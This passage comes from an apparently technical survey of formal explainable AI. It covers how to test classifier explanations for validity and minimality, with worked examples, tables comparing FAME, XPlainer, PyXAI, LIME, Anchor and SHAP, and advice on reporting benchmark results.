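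According to De Palma and colleagues, tools can compute explanations and prove them minimal for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs, the units that switch on or off inside a network. They also tried image networks with about 230,000 ReLUs, limiting each call to 60 seconds. The standard method ran for several hours per image and found no counterexamples. Every pixel in those explanations was kept because a call timed out, so there was no evidence that any particular pixel was needed. When unknown pixels were free to vary, the method did find counterexamples on networks of this size.

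An incomplete verifier can fail to prove a true guarantee even with unlimited time. The first phase of FAME uses such a verifier, so it never makes an unsafe removal but can miss a safe one. It stops when the verifier cannot prove any further removal safe, and Boumazouza and colleagues warn that "minimality is relative to the verifier". A second phase searches for counterexamples to show which features are needed, then, if necessary, runs VeriX+ with an exact verifier on the rest.

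The table compares the phases on networks that recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and traffic signs (GTSRB). It gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time to compute it.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, first phase | FAME, both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280.2 features, 13.9 s | 225.1 features, 8.8 s | 224.4 features, 13.7 s |
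| Digits, convolutional | 159.8 features, 56.7 s | 122.1 features, 5.6 s | 113.5 features, 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313.4 features, 56.2 s | 332.7 features, 5.3 s | 332.7 features, 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338.3 features, 185.0 s | 322.4 features, 7.4 s | 322.4 features, 138.1 s |

On the convolutional network for digits, the second phase removed about nine features on average, or 7% of the explanation. On the other three networks it removed less than one feature on average, and on one of these, the convolutional network for signs, it removed none, though the average time rose from 7 seconds to 138. The extra time was spent showing that nothing could be removed, which the first phase could not do.

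The last row also shows that size is a poor sign of redundancy. VeriX+ alone returned minimal sets averaging 338 features, while FAME's first phase returned sets averaging 322 features that were not proven minimal. The two tools removed features in different orders and reached different explanations.

Making each test easier also lets an explainer finish more tests within a time limit. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses simplified versions of the network and adds detail back when a simplified version is too coarse to decide a test. With time limits of 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for the image dataset CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for GTSRB, the method produced substantially smaller explanations than standard deletion.

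### Errors in the description of the model

A solver works with a logical description of the model, so its conclusions about the model can be wrong even when its reasoning is correct. A loose description allows inputs or scores that the model cannot have. A common cause is a missing domain theory, without which deletion can keep both "above 20" and "above 30", although the second condition implies the first.

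For contrastive explanations, the same omission produces invalid results, because the only change that alters the class may be impossible. PyXAI's developers say that two wrong contrastive explanations attributed to their tool, one for a random forest and one for a boosted tree, do not occur when the theory is enabled.

Rounding can create or hide a counterexample when two scores are close. In the iris model, a petal length of 1.4 guarantees setosa a score of 0.72284, while versicolor can score at most 0.64125. Suppose an encoding rounded each tree's output to one decimal place. Setosa would score 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and versicolor could reach the same sum. If the solver counted ties as counterexamples, it would reject {petal length}, and deletion would return {sepal width, petal length}. Fixing sepal width at 3.5 lowers versicolor's score and removes the tie, which doesn't exist in the real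 model. An actual encoding would round much less, so the scores would have to be much closer for this to happen.

If the encoding wrongly gives tied votes to the instance's class, the oracle misses real counterexamples, and an abductive explanation can be invalid. If it wrongly gives them to another class, the oracle reports false counterexamples, and the explanation can be redundant. PyXAI's developers have since fixed its tie-breaking bug.

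### Finding the step that went wrong

A log of the deletion run is often enough to trace a failure. Suppose an abductive explanation is redundant because it contains feature i, which could be removed. When the tool tested feature i, the correct answer was already "no counterexample", because the set it tested contained everything in the final explanation except i. The log entry for feature i then points to the cause:

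- If there is no entry, the tool skipped the test.
- If the entry is a time-out, a longer limit or a stronger verifier may settle the question.
- If the entry is a counterexample, the evaluator should run the model on it. If the model gives it the instance's class, the encoding or the solver is wrong. If the model gives it another class, the input must be one that the domain theory or distance limit rules out.

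To find the mistake behind an invalid explanation, the evaluator takes a counterexample and lists the features in which it differs from the instance. The run must have dropped all of them. The mistake came no later than the step that dropped the last of these features, because from then on this counterexample applied to the current set. For example, (1,0,0,1) is a counterexample to {4} and differs from the instance in features 1 and 3. The faulty run dropped feature 1 and later feature 3, so the evaluator should check the test of feature 3, where the time-out occurred.

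### Refining a redundant explanation

Deletion can start from any valid set, so a tool refines a redundant explanation by running deletion on only the features in that explanation. Starting from {1,2,4}, it keeps feature 1, drops feature 2 and keeps feature 4. The result, {1,4}, is an AXp and a subset of the original explanation.

The original explanation may contain more than one AXp, in which case the order of testing again determines which one the tool returns. For example, {1,3,4} becomes {3,4} if the tool tests feature 1 first and {1,4} if it tests feature 3 first. The tool has to confirm that the explanation is valid before refining it, because deletion returns an invalid explanation unchanged.

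### Repairing an invalid explanation

Removing features cannot repair an invalid explanation, because it lacks something. Ignatiev and colleagues repair it by adding all the other features and then running deletion, testing the original features last so that they are more likely to stay. For example, to repair {1,2}, the tool starts from {1,2,3,4}. It drops feature 3, keeps 4, keeps 1 and drops 2, leaving {1,4}, which retains one of the two original features.

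In the main example, an animal model classifies a pit viper as a reptile. The sampling tool Anchor gave four reasons: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. The toad in the same dataset has all four properties, but the model classifies it as an amphibian, so Anchor's explanation is invalid. The repaired explanation is "no feathers, no milk, backbone, no fins, no legs, tail". It keeps two of Anchor's reasons and removes the other two, hair and teeth, which are irrelevant because the model never tests them.

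The trees' scores show that the repaired explanation has an alternative. If the animal has a tail, "amphibian" scores −0.0547, which is below the lowest possible score for "reptile", −0.0445. If the tail can vary, "amphibian" can reach 0.0079, but a venomous animal still scores higher as a reptile, at 0.0290. "Venomous" could therefore replace "tail", and which of them stays depends on the order of the tests.

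The method needs only one oracle call per feature, but it does not guarantee the smallest possible change to the original explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues chose it because finding the smallest change is probably a much harder problem.

### Computing times

Ignatiev and colleagues used their tool, XPlainer, to refine and repair explanations from Anchor and from LIME, another sampling method, for boosted trees with 50 trees per class. Most of these explanations were invalid on four of the five datasets, so repair was more common than refining. The table gives average times in seconds.

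| Dataset | Features | Check validity | Refine | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 12 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Lending (bad loans) | 9 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Recidivism | 15 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 11 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| German (credit risk) | 21 | 1.33 | 1.89 | 8.26 |

Repair tests every feature the model uses, while refining tests only those in the explanation, which probably accounts for most of the difference on the German credit data. The comparison is not exact, because different explanations needed repair and refining. Even in 2019, refining took less than two seconds on average on every dataset, so computing time was a weak reason to leave unneeded features in explanations of models this size.

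Finding the smallest explanation took longer than finding one from which no feature could be removed. On the German data, XPlainer took 7.14 seconds to find the smallest explanation inside a redundant one, and 63.02 seconds for repair, which in this mode meant computing a smallest explanation from scratch.

The method for finding a smallest explanation builds the set up instead of cutting it down. At each step, it tests a smallest set that could still be valid. If the oracle returns a counterexample, the explanation must contain at least one of the features that the counterexample changes. In the four-feature example, the method first tests the empty set. If the oracle returns (0,0,1,0), the explanation must contain feature 4. The method then tests {4}, and the counterexample (1,0,0,1) shows that the explanation must also contain feature 1 or 3. The next set tested, for instance {1,4}, is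 valid and therefore a smallest explanation.

Deletion has a valid set at every step, so a tool that reaches an overall time limit can still return a valid explanation, though it may be redundant. The other method has only invalid sets until its last step, so a tool that stops early should report that it has no explanation.

The 2019 times are now mainly of historical interest. XPlainer used an SMT solver, which handles arithmetic as well as logic. In 2026, Izza and colleagues reported that their SAT and MaxSAT encodings often outperformed SMT-based methods on tree ensembles.

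Listing all the explanations of an instance is harder than finding one, and time limits still matter when listing them for tree ensembles. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) compares PyXAI, which uses SAT solvers, with answer set programming, another form of automated logical reasoning. Answer set programming had difficulty listing explanations for random forests within the time limit, and PyXAI did better at listing contrastive ones. The paper's average explanation lengths for random forests cover only the runs that finished, and the two methods may have finished on different instances, so a shorter average is not evidence that one method leaves fewer unneeded features.

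## Explanations left redundant by design

Some explanation methods skip the test for unneeded features or replace it with an easier one, so their explanations can be redundant even when the solver, the encoding and the time limit cause no problems. This usually makes the method faster and sometimes makes the explanation shorter. Whether the unneeded features count as an error depends on what the developers said the method would return.

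### Decision-tree paths

The most familiar example is the path an input follows through a decision tree. The conditions on the path guarantee the predicted class, because every input that meets them ends at the same leaf. But a tree has to test features in some order, and a test that separates other inputs may be unnecessary for explaining this one.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that a path can be longer than an AXp by any factor. Their proof uses a classifier that returns 1 when at least one of its m yes-or-no features is 1. Whatever order the tree tests the features in, a branch ends at the first feature equal to 1 or continues until all m have been tested. The longest path to class 1 therefore tests all m features, and only the last is 1, although that value guarantees class 1 by itself.

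With 100 features, 99 of the features on the longest path are irrelevant. The argument holds for every tree that computes this function, so a better learning algorithm cannot avoid the problem. In general, a tree has no redundant paths only if the conditions on each path form a prime implicant for that path's class. Izza and colleagues argue that few functions allow such a tree.

### How often paths are redundant

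To see how common the problem is, Izza and colleagues trained trees on public datasets with two learning tools, Interpretable AI (IAI) and the older ITI. IAI is meant to produce trees that people can understand, and the researchers limited its trees to a depth of six. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the IAI trees were redundant, compared with 46.9% for ITI. The IAI rates varied widely between datasets.

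| Dataset | Redundant paths | Share of the feature space they cover | Unneeded features on a redundant path, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 86% | 89% | 45% |
| Mushroom | 80% | 44% | 24% |
| Lending | 73% | 80% | 25% |
| Adult | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| Contraceptive | 8% | 2% | 37% |
| Letter | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Pendigits | 0% | 0% | – |

The first two columns of figures can differ because short paths cover more inputs than long ones. In the example from the proof, a tree with ten features has 11 paths, nine of them redundant. Those nine cover just under half of the inputs, because the first path, which is not redundant, covers half.

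Published example trees also have redundant paths. Izza and colleagues checked 24 trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers, and every one had at least one redundant path. In a tree from a medical application, 13 of the 20 paths were redundant. Even in the published trees from OSDT and GOSDT, two learning tools that search for the best small tree, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant.

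One path in a deep tree trained on thyroid data has 40 tests, while its AXps have five or six features. These trees often test the same feature several times on one path, so subtracting one number from the other overstates how many features are unneeded.

The rates may also be too low for tools that explain an instance's exact values, because Izza and colleagues tested the path's conditions instead of those values. In the earlier lender example, the path "income above 20, permanent job" would pass their test, even though the feature set {income, job} is redundant for an applicant who earns exactly 33.

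### Is a redundant path an error?

In *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) treat redundant paths as a critical limitation of models that are supposed to be interpretable. They imagine a bank manager whose new "interpretable" system gives explanations so long that loan applicants complain. They also write that often more than 80% of a tree's paths give unnecessarily long explanations. That figure matches the worst trees in the table but is far above the averages.

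*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) instead lists the path as one of several kinds of explanation and calls it the direct reason. Its example is a tree that recognises a type of orchid from four yes-or-no features. For a flower with all four, the direct reason is {1,2,3,4}, while the AXps are {1,4} and {2,3,4}. The path is therefore redundant, even though every feature on it is relevant.

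The direct reason has the advantage of being unique. Audemard and colleagues found a handwritten digit for which a decision tree's prediction has 482,185,073,664 AXps, some of them very different from each other, and a tool that returns an AXp has to pick one. The direct reason also records how the tree reached its answer.

Removing redundant features from a path takes too little time to justify skipping it. Izza and colleagues needed 0.06 seconds on average to remove the redundancy from an IAI tree that had taken 70 seconds to train. If a tool labels its output as the path, users know what they are getting, but if it presents the path as the set of features needed for the decision, including unneeded features is an error.

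### Random forests

Compromising on minimality is easier to justify for random forests, because finding an AXp for one requires a solver. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, by Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, defines two kinds of explanation that are easier to compute, for forests that decide between two classes by majority vote.

The direct reason for a forest combines the conditions along the paths of all the trees that voted for the winning class. Those trees will vote the same way for any input that meets these conditions, so the predicted class cannot change. The set of conditions can be very long and is not guaranteed to be minimal.

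A majoritary reason is a minimal set of conditions under which a particular majority of the trees always votes for the class. If any condition is removed, no particular majority is guaranteed to do so. Requiring the same majority throughout is stricter than validity, which requires a majority for every input that meets the conditions but lets the trees in that majority differ between inputs.

An example with three trees and four yes-or-no features shows the difference. For the instance (1,1,1,1), which gets class 1, the explanations are:

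| Kind of explanation | Feature sets |
|---|---|
| Direct reason | {1,2,3,4} |
| Majoritary reasons | {1,2,4}, {1,3,4}, {2,3,4} |
| Sufficient reasons (AXps) | {1,4}, {2,3,4} |

When x₁ = 1 and x₄ = 1, the second tree always votes 1. The third tree also votes 1 if x₂ = 1, and the first does if x₂ = 0. Class 1 therefore always wins, so {1,4} is an AXp. But only the second tree's vote is certain, so {1,4} is not a majoritary reason. Adding feature 2 makes the third tree's vote certain too, and adding feature 3 makes the first tree's vote certain.

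Majoritary reasons are easy to compute because each tree can be checked separately. The method is ordinary deletion, except that it drops a condition whenever the remaining conditions still guarantee the prediction in a majority of trees. It uses no solver, and its running time is at most proportional to the number of conditions times the size of the forest.

Audemard and colleagues proved that, for forests of three or more trees, even the shortest majoritary reason can contain arbitrarily many more features than any AXp.

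### When the redundant explanation is shorter

In practice, the majoritary reasons that Audemard and colleagues computed were usually slightly shorter than the AXps. They used 15 datasets, explained 250 predictions for each and allowed 600 seconds per explanation. They published plots for three of the datasets:

| Dataset | Features | Trees in each forest | Approximate length of both kinds of explanation |
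|---|---|---|---|
| Placement (students finding jobs) | 13 | 25 | 8 to 48 conditions |
| Gisette (handwritten digits) | 5,000 | 85 | 250 to 330 conditions |
| Dorothea (molecules) | 100,000 | 71 | 150 to 270 conditions |

The majoritary reasons came out shorter even though each one contains an AXp that is no longer than itself. This is possible because an instance can have many AXps, and the solver returned one without trying to make it short. For majoritary reasons, Audemard and colleagues ran deletion in 50 random orders and kept the shortest result. The comparison therefore pits the best of 50 quick attempts against one slow attempt, and is little evidence of which kind of explanation is naturally shorter.

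They also looked for the shortest explanation of each kind. Within 600 seconds, they found a shortest AXp for only ten predictions, all from one dataset about reoffending. They found shortest majoritary reasons for the placement data, but not for gisette or dorothea. For those two, they used a MaxSAT solver that improves its answer step by step. Every intermediate answer is valid, and after ten seconds the answers could already be much shorter than the AXps.

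These findings agree with the theory. Deciding whether a majoritary reason of at most a given size exists is NP-complete. The same question for AXps is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class believed to be harder, where even checking a proposed answer may require a solver.

A user who wants a short explanation may reasonably prefer a majoritary reason of 20 conditions to an AXp of 25. A tool can also produce an explanation that is both short and subset-minimal by using an oracle to delete redundant conditions from the majoritary reason, which leaves an AXp of at most 20 conditions.

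### Boosted trees

The trees in a boosted-tree model add numbers to a score instead of voting, so an explanation can't guarantee a majority. PyXAI's tree-specific reasons use a similar shortcut. The tool finds the lowest value each tree can give while the chosen conditions hold, then adds these values. If the predicted class still wins with that total, the explanation is valid. A tree-specific reason is a set of conditions that passes this test but would fail it if any condition were removed.

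The test can be too pessimistic, because the trees may not be able to reach their lowest values for the same input. Suppose a model with two yes-or-no features returns class 1 when the total of three trees is positive. The third tree gives 0 if x₁ = 1 and −5 if x₁ = 0. The first two trees test only x₂. With x₁ fixed at 1, the values are:

| Tree | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 0 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
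| First | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Second | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | −2 |

For the instance (1,1), the only AXp is {1}, because the total is 1 whatever x₂ is. But with only x₁ fixed, the sum of the lowest values is −2, so {1} fails the test. Fixing x₂ at 1 as well raises the sum to 1, so the tree-specific reason is {1,2}, even though feature 2 is irrelevant.

The tool has done what the definition requires, and it only had to check each tree separately. An exact test would have to consider the trees together, which requires a solver when there are many. As with forests, a tool could then run deletion on {1,2} with an oracle and obtain {1}.

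### Neural networks

Some tools for neural networks prove that an explanation is valid but only partly prove that it is minimal, as the first phase of FAME does. Users can still rely on the explanation for every input within the stated distance of the instance. However, they do not know how many more features could be removed, since "approximately minimal" sets no limit on the number of redundant features.

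A tool can often use the counterexamples it has already found to put an upper limit on the number of redundant features, since only features not proved necessary can be redundant. In De Palma and colleagues' breast cancer example, only feature 6 of {6,7,9} was proved necessary, so at most two of the three features can be removed.

The limit is useful only if the search finds counterexamples, which the standard method failed to do on De Palma and colleagues' large image networks. A report of "valid, with 40 features proved necessary and 12 undecided" is much more informative than "approximately minimal".

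### Explanations that hold with a given probability

All the methods so far produce explanations that guarantee the class. A probabilistic explanation drops this guarantee so that it can use fewer features. It requires only that at least a share δ of the inputs that agree with the instance on the chosen features get the instance's class. The threshold δ is between 0 and 1, and setting it to 1 gives the usual definition of validity.

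*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the abductive explanation (AXp) of a decision tree's prediction is {1,3}. Feature 3 alone preserves the class for 15 of the 16 inputs that share its value, or 93.75%, so {3} is enough when the threshold δ is 0.93. One counterexample no longer makes an explanation wrong, so the evaluator has to count or estimate the counterexamples. The count treats all inputs as equally likely, so the percentage may differ for the cases that occur in practice.

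Under this relaxation, testing single removals also no longer proves minimality, because adding a feature can lower the probability. Suppose two features each take the values 1, 2 and 3, and the instance is (1,1). The class stays the same at (1,1) and at the four points where neither feature is 1, and changes at the other four.

| Features fixed | Inputs that agree | Inputs with the same class | Probability |
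|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | 5/9 |
| {1} | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| {2} | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let the probability threshold δ be 0.5. The set {1,2} meets the threshold, but so does the empty set, which has a probability of 5/9. Removing just one of the two features lowers the probability to 1/3, so an evaluator who tested only single removals would wrongly call {1,2} minimal.

Izza, Huang and colleagues call a set like {1,2} locally minimal, meaning that it reaches the threshold but removing any single feature takes it below. Removing several features at once may still leave a set that reaches the threshold. For ordinary AXps, local minimality and subset-minimality are the same.

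### What deletion guarantees for probabilistic explanations

One pass of deletion may not achieve even local minimality. Take a classifier with three yes-or-no features that returns 1 when x₃ = 1 and either x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 0. Let the instance be (1,1,1) and δ be 0.7.

| Feature tested | Set without it | Probability | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2,3} | 1/2 | Keep 1 |
| 2 | {1,3} | 1 | Drop 2 |
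| 3 | {1} | 1/2 | Keep 3 |

The result is {1,3}. But feature 1 can now be removed, because {3} alone has a probability of 3/4. Feature 1 was needed only while feature 2 was fixed, and deletion did not test it again after dropping feature 2. The algorithm that Izza, Huang and colleagues print for finding locally minimal explanations also makes a single pass, so it would return {1,3}. Repeating the pass until it removes nothing fixes this problem but still does not ensure subset-minimality, as the two-feature example shows.

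A complete check is harder. *Unifying Formal Explanations* cites a proof that finding a subset-minimal probabilistic explanation is NP-hard even for decision trees, whereas finding an ordinary AXp of a tree takes polynomial time. For an explanation with ten features, an evaluator can test all 1,023 proper subsets. For longer explanations of decision trees, Izza, Huang and colleagues describe a solver query that leaves the dropped features free, requires at least one more to be free, and checks whether any set of features that remains fixed still reaches the threshold.

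The gap between the two kinds of minimality seems to matter little for decision trees in practice. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* reports that, in earlier experiments, 99.8% of the explanations computed by the less computationally demanding method were subset-minimal. That is a good reason to use the method, but it does not prove that any particular explanation is subset-minimal.

The same paper extends the approach to random forests and binarized neural networks, whose internal signals take only two values. Counting the inputs exactly is too slow for these models, so the paper proposes two algorithms that estimate the probability, one by approximate counting and the other by sampling. Explanations for the binarized networks were between one third and two thirds shorter than AXps. Users of these explanations accept a small chance that the class will differ, a weaker form of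 minimality, and a probability that is only estimated.

Checking single removals is enough again if the explanation is about the whole classifier. *Unifying Formal Explanations* defines a global version that takes, for each input, the probability that inputs agreeing with it on the chosen features share its class, and averages this over all inputs. Adding a feature never lowers this average. In the two-feature example with only two classes, the average is 41/81 (about 0.51) with nothing fixed, 5/9 with either feature fixed, and 1 with both. At δ = 0.5, removing either feature from {1,2} leaves a set that passes, so the test correctly finds that {1,2} is redundant.

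### Judging a tool by what it promises

An evaluator should first test an explanation against the kind of minimality the tool's makers promise, because only a failure of that test shows the tool is faulty. A second test, for subset-minimality, shows users how the explanation compares with an AXp.

| Explanation | Minimality promised | What would show a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Tree path or direct reason | None | The conditions are not those on the relevant paths |
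| Majoritary reason | No condition can go without losing the guaranteed majority | A majority is still certain after removing a condition |
| Tree-specific reason | No condition can go without failing the sum of lowest values | The sum still favours the class after removing a condition |
| Approximately minimal set | Whatever the verifier could prove | The set is invalid, or a feature reported as necessary can go |
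| Locally minimal probabilistic explanation | No single feature can go at the stated δ | The probability is still at least δ after removing one feature |
| AXp or sufficient reason | No feature or condition can go | The class is still certain after removing one |

In the three-tree forest, the report should describe {1,2,4} as valid and minimal as a majoritary reason, but redundant as an AXp because feature 2 can be removed. Returning {1,2,3,4} as a majoritary reason would be a fault, since {1,2,4} already guarantees a majority. Labelling {1,2,4} a "sufficient reason" would also be a fault, because a sufficient reason must be subset-minimal.

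## Reporting invalid and redundant explanations across a benchmark

To evaluate a tool on a whole dataset, an evaluator tests one explanation per instance and counts how many are invalid, how many are redundant and how many are abductive explanations (AXps). Each explanation falls into exactly one category, so the three shares add up to 100% if the solver finishes every test.

### Names for the three verdicts

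Ignatiev and colleagues used this scheme in 2019 to test LIME and Anchor. They called invalid explanations optimistic, redundant ones pessimistic and AXps realistic. *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) renamed these categories incorrect, redundant and correct.

Darwiche and Hirth kept the 2019 names but defined "optimistic" more narrowly, as a proper subset of an AXp. In the four-feature example, only four of the ten invalid sets (∅, {1}, {3} and {4}) fit that definition. Their scheme has no name for the other six, including {1,2} and {1,3}, or for Anchor's explanation of the pit viper, the main example of an optimistic explanation in the 2019 study. That explanation includes hair and teeth, which the model never tests, so it is not a subset of any AXp.

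Papers also use the word "correct" inconsistently. Yu and colleagues call any valid explanation correct, even a redundant one. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) reprints the Anchor results with only AXps in the "correct" column, but also writes that redundancy does not make an explanation incorrect.

| Verdict | Ignatiev and colleagues | Ignatiev | Darwiche and Hirth | Yu and colleagues |
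|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid, part of an AXp | Optimistic | Incorrect | Optimistic | Not correct |
| Invalid, not part of any AXp | Optimistic | Incorrect | No name | Not correct |
| Valid but redundant | Pessimistic | Redundant | Pessimistic | Correct |
| AXp | Realistic | Correct | Sufficient reason | Correct |

The newer term "weak AXp" is similarly ambiguous. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (November 2026) treats strong AXps as a subset of weak ones, while Marques-Silva's 2023 paper at one point reserves "weak" for valid sets that are not minimal. A column headed "weak AXps" could therefore cover all valid explanations or only the redundant ones.

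### The 2019 and 2020 results

Ignatiev and colleagues used XGBoost to train boosted tree models with 50 trees per class and a depth of three. The five datasets contained 15,467 distinct instances, and the researchers explained each one once because a model gives duplicates the same prediction. Their 2019 study covered LIME and Anchor, and Ignatiev added results for SHAP in 2020. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

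| Dataset (instances) | Tool | Invalid | Redundant | AXp | Redundant, as a share of valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (5,579) | LIME | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% | 20% |
| | Anchor | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 8% |
| | SHAP | 70.7% | 10.2% | 19.1% | 35% |
| Lending (4,414) | LIME | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% | 1% |
| | Anchor | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 0% |
| | SHAP | 17.0% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 3% |
| Recidivism (3,696) | LIME | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 78% |
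| | Anchor | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 67% |
| | SHAP | 85.9% | 7.9% | 6.2% | 56% |
| Compas (778) | LIME | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% | 73% |
| | Anchor | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 11% |
| | SHAP | 60.4% | 27.8% | 11.8% | 70% |
| German (1,000) | LIME | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 99% |
| | Anchor | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 67% |
| | SHAP | 63.0% | 37.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

On four of the five datasets, most explanations from all three tools were invalid. The exception was lending, probably because its AXps contain only 1.4 features on average, so a tool that finds the one decisive feature is usually right. Anchor had the fewest invalid explanations on lending, LIME on adult, and SHAP on the other three datasets.

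### Choosing the denominator

The "redundant" column gives the number of redundant explanations as a share of all explanations, including invalid ones, which cannot count as redundant. A low figure may therefore mean only that few explanations were valid. On the German credit data, only three of Anchor's 1,000 explanations were valid and two of those were redundant, which the column reports as 0.2%.

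Measuring redundancy as a share of valid explanations, rather than of all explanations, can reverse a ranking of explainers. On the recidivism data, SHAP had the highest redundancy of the three explainers as a share of all explanations (7.9%) and Anchor had the lowest (0.4%), but SHAP had the lowest as a share of valid explanations.

Both figures are useful. The share of all explanations that are redundant is how often users will get a redundant one. The share of valid explanations that are redundant measures how often a tool includes unneeded features when it has kept enough to guarantee the class.

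The second figure is unreliable when few explanations are valid. Anchor had only three valid explanations for the German data, so changing one verdict would move its 67% to 33% or 100%. The tools' valid explanations may also be for different instances, some easier to explain than others. A fairer comparison of two tools would also report the results for instances where both gave valid explanations.

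Combining the invalid and redundant shares into one failure rate hides differences in how often the tools' explanations are valid. On the German data, 37% of SHAP's explanations were valid, compared with 14.7% of LIME's and 0.3% of Anchor's, but the combined failure rate was 100% for SHAP and 99.9% for both LIME and Anchor.

Averages across datasets also depend on how the datasets are weighted. Anchor's average invalid rate is 73% if each dataset counts equally but 64% if each explanation does. The second average gives more weight to the large lending dataset, where Anchor's invalid rate was lower.

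### How the length setting affects the results

LIME gives each feature a weight, and the user chooses how many features to include. Ignatiev and colleagues set this number to the size of an AXp that their tool, XPlainer, had found for the same instance. An ordinary user would not know that size.

The setting also limited how often LIME's explanations could be redundant. A redundant explanation contains an AXp with fewer features, so LIME could return a redundant explanation only if the instance had a shorter AXp than the one used to set the explanation's length. In the four-feature example, both AXps have two features, so LIME would also return two, and no set of two features is redundant.

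The average sizes fit this account. On lending, both the subset-minimal explanations and the smallest possible ones averaged 1.4 features, and only 0.4% of LIME's explanations were redundant. On compas, the subset-minimal explanations averaged 4.4 features and the smallest possible ones 3.6, and 20.6% of LIME's explanations were redundant. A higher setting would generally have produced fewer invalid explanations and more redundant ones.

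SHAP also scores every feature, so its results depend on the cutoff the evaluator chooses. Ignatiev's 2020 paper gives no rule for choosing it. Yu and colleagues later kept only the features whose weights supported the prediction, for both LIME and SHAP.

Anchor determines how long its explanations are, and they were usually short. On the German data they averaged 2.2 features, while the subset-minimal explanations averaged 9.0. This helps explain why so many of Anchor's explanations were invalid and so few were redundant. But at least one contained all 21 features. At least six were unnecessary, because XPlainer's longest subset-minimal explanation for that dataset had 15.

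### The objection that these tools never promised a guarantee

One can object that the study judged the tools by a standard their makers never claimed to meet. Anchor is the clearest case. *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019) formally defines an anchor as a set of conditions for which inputs that meet them get the predicted class with a probability above a threshold close to 1. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which describes an early version of the method, the expected probability was about 95%. An explanation could meet that threshold and still be invalid in the formal sense.

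Ignatiev and colleagues accept that explanations computed near one instance will often fail elsewhere, but Ignatiev argues that such explanations may be of little use to a person making a decision. The toad that disproves Anchor's explanation of the pit viper is an ordinary input from the same dataset. Marques-Silva replies that Anchor's developers also describe an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". A set of features with that property would be valid. In his 2026 talk, Marques-Silva adds that researchers often call explanations "local" without defining the term.

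Narodytska and colleagues also tested Anchor against its own standard, precision, which is the share of an explanation's matching inputs that get the predicted class. They trained binarized neural networks on three of the datasets and used a program that estimates how many inputs satisfy a logical formula. Ignatiev reports the averages over 300 samples whose explanations Anchor had all rated at about 0.99. Ignatiev's poster for the same paper specifies that the nearby inputs differed from the instance by at most 50%.

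| Dataset | Anchor's estimate | Precision over all inputs | Precision over nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Lending | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Recidivism | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Precision was higher near the instance but still well below Anchor's estimates, so the local scope of the explanations accounts for only part of the gap. Another part may come from how the inputs were weighted, since the count treats all inputs as equally likely, while Anchor normally samples inputs that resemble the data. However, in their work on probabilistic explanations, Izza and colleagues tried Anchor with both kinds of sampling on decision trees and reported that neither gave precise and short explanations.

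A related objection is that some counterexamples could never occur. Yu and colleagues addressed this by testing explanations on 62 versions of 24 datasets, with and without rules learned from the data. The table gives the average share of valid explanations for boosted trees.

| Tool | All inputs allowed | Only inputs that obey the rules |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38% | 61% |
| SHAP | 73% | 94% |
| Anchor | 14% | 73% |

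Excluding inputs that broke a rule cut Anchor's average invalid rate from 86% to 27%. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because a real input could easily break a rule and be excluded. Each rule held for about 99% of unseen cases on average, but there were about 2,000 rules per dataset.

The objection is partly right, because a high invalid rate over all inputs does not prove that a tool failed to do what its makers intended. But such a rate does mean that users cannot treat the explanations as guarantees, and the precision figures show that Anchor's own estimates could be far too high.

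### What a sound report contains

For each tool and dataset, a report should give:

- the number of explanations tested, and how many were invalid, redundant, minimal or unresolved
- redundancy as a share of all explanations and as a share of valid ones
- the number of surplus features in the redundant explanations
- separate rows for abductive and contrastive explanations
- the definition used, including the parts, the allowed inputs and any rule for cutting a ranked list
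- the evidence for each failure

The 2019 and 2020 percentages add up to 100, with no category for unfinished tests, but results for larger models need one. Suppose a tool produces 600 valid explanations, of which 100 are redundant, 450 are minimal and 50 are unresolved because the solver ran out of time. Between 17% and 25% of the valid explanations are then redundant. Leaving out the 50 unresolved cases would give a figure of 18% and hide the uncertainty.

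A redundancy rate does not distinguish an explanation with one surplus feature from one with ten. Counting the surplus features does, but the count can depend on the order in which features are removed. For the function "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃" and the instance (1,1,1), the set {1,2,3} can shrink to {1} or to {2,3}, so it has either two surplus features or one. The report should say whether its count comes from a single deletion run or from a search for the smallest AXp inside the explanation.

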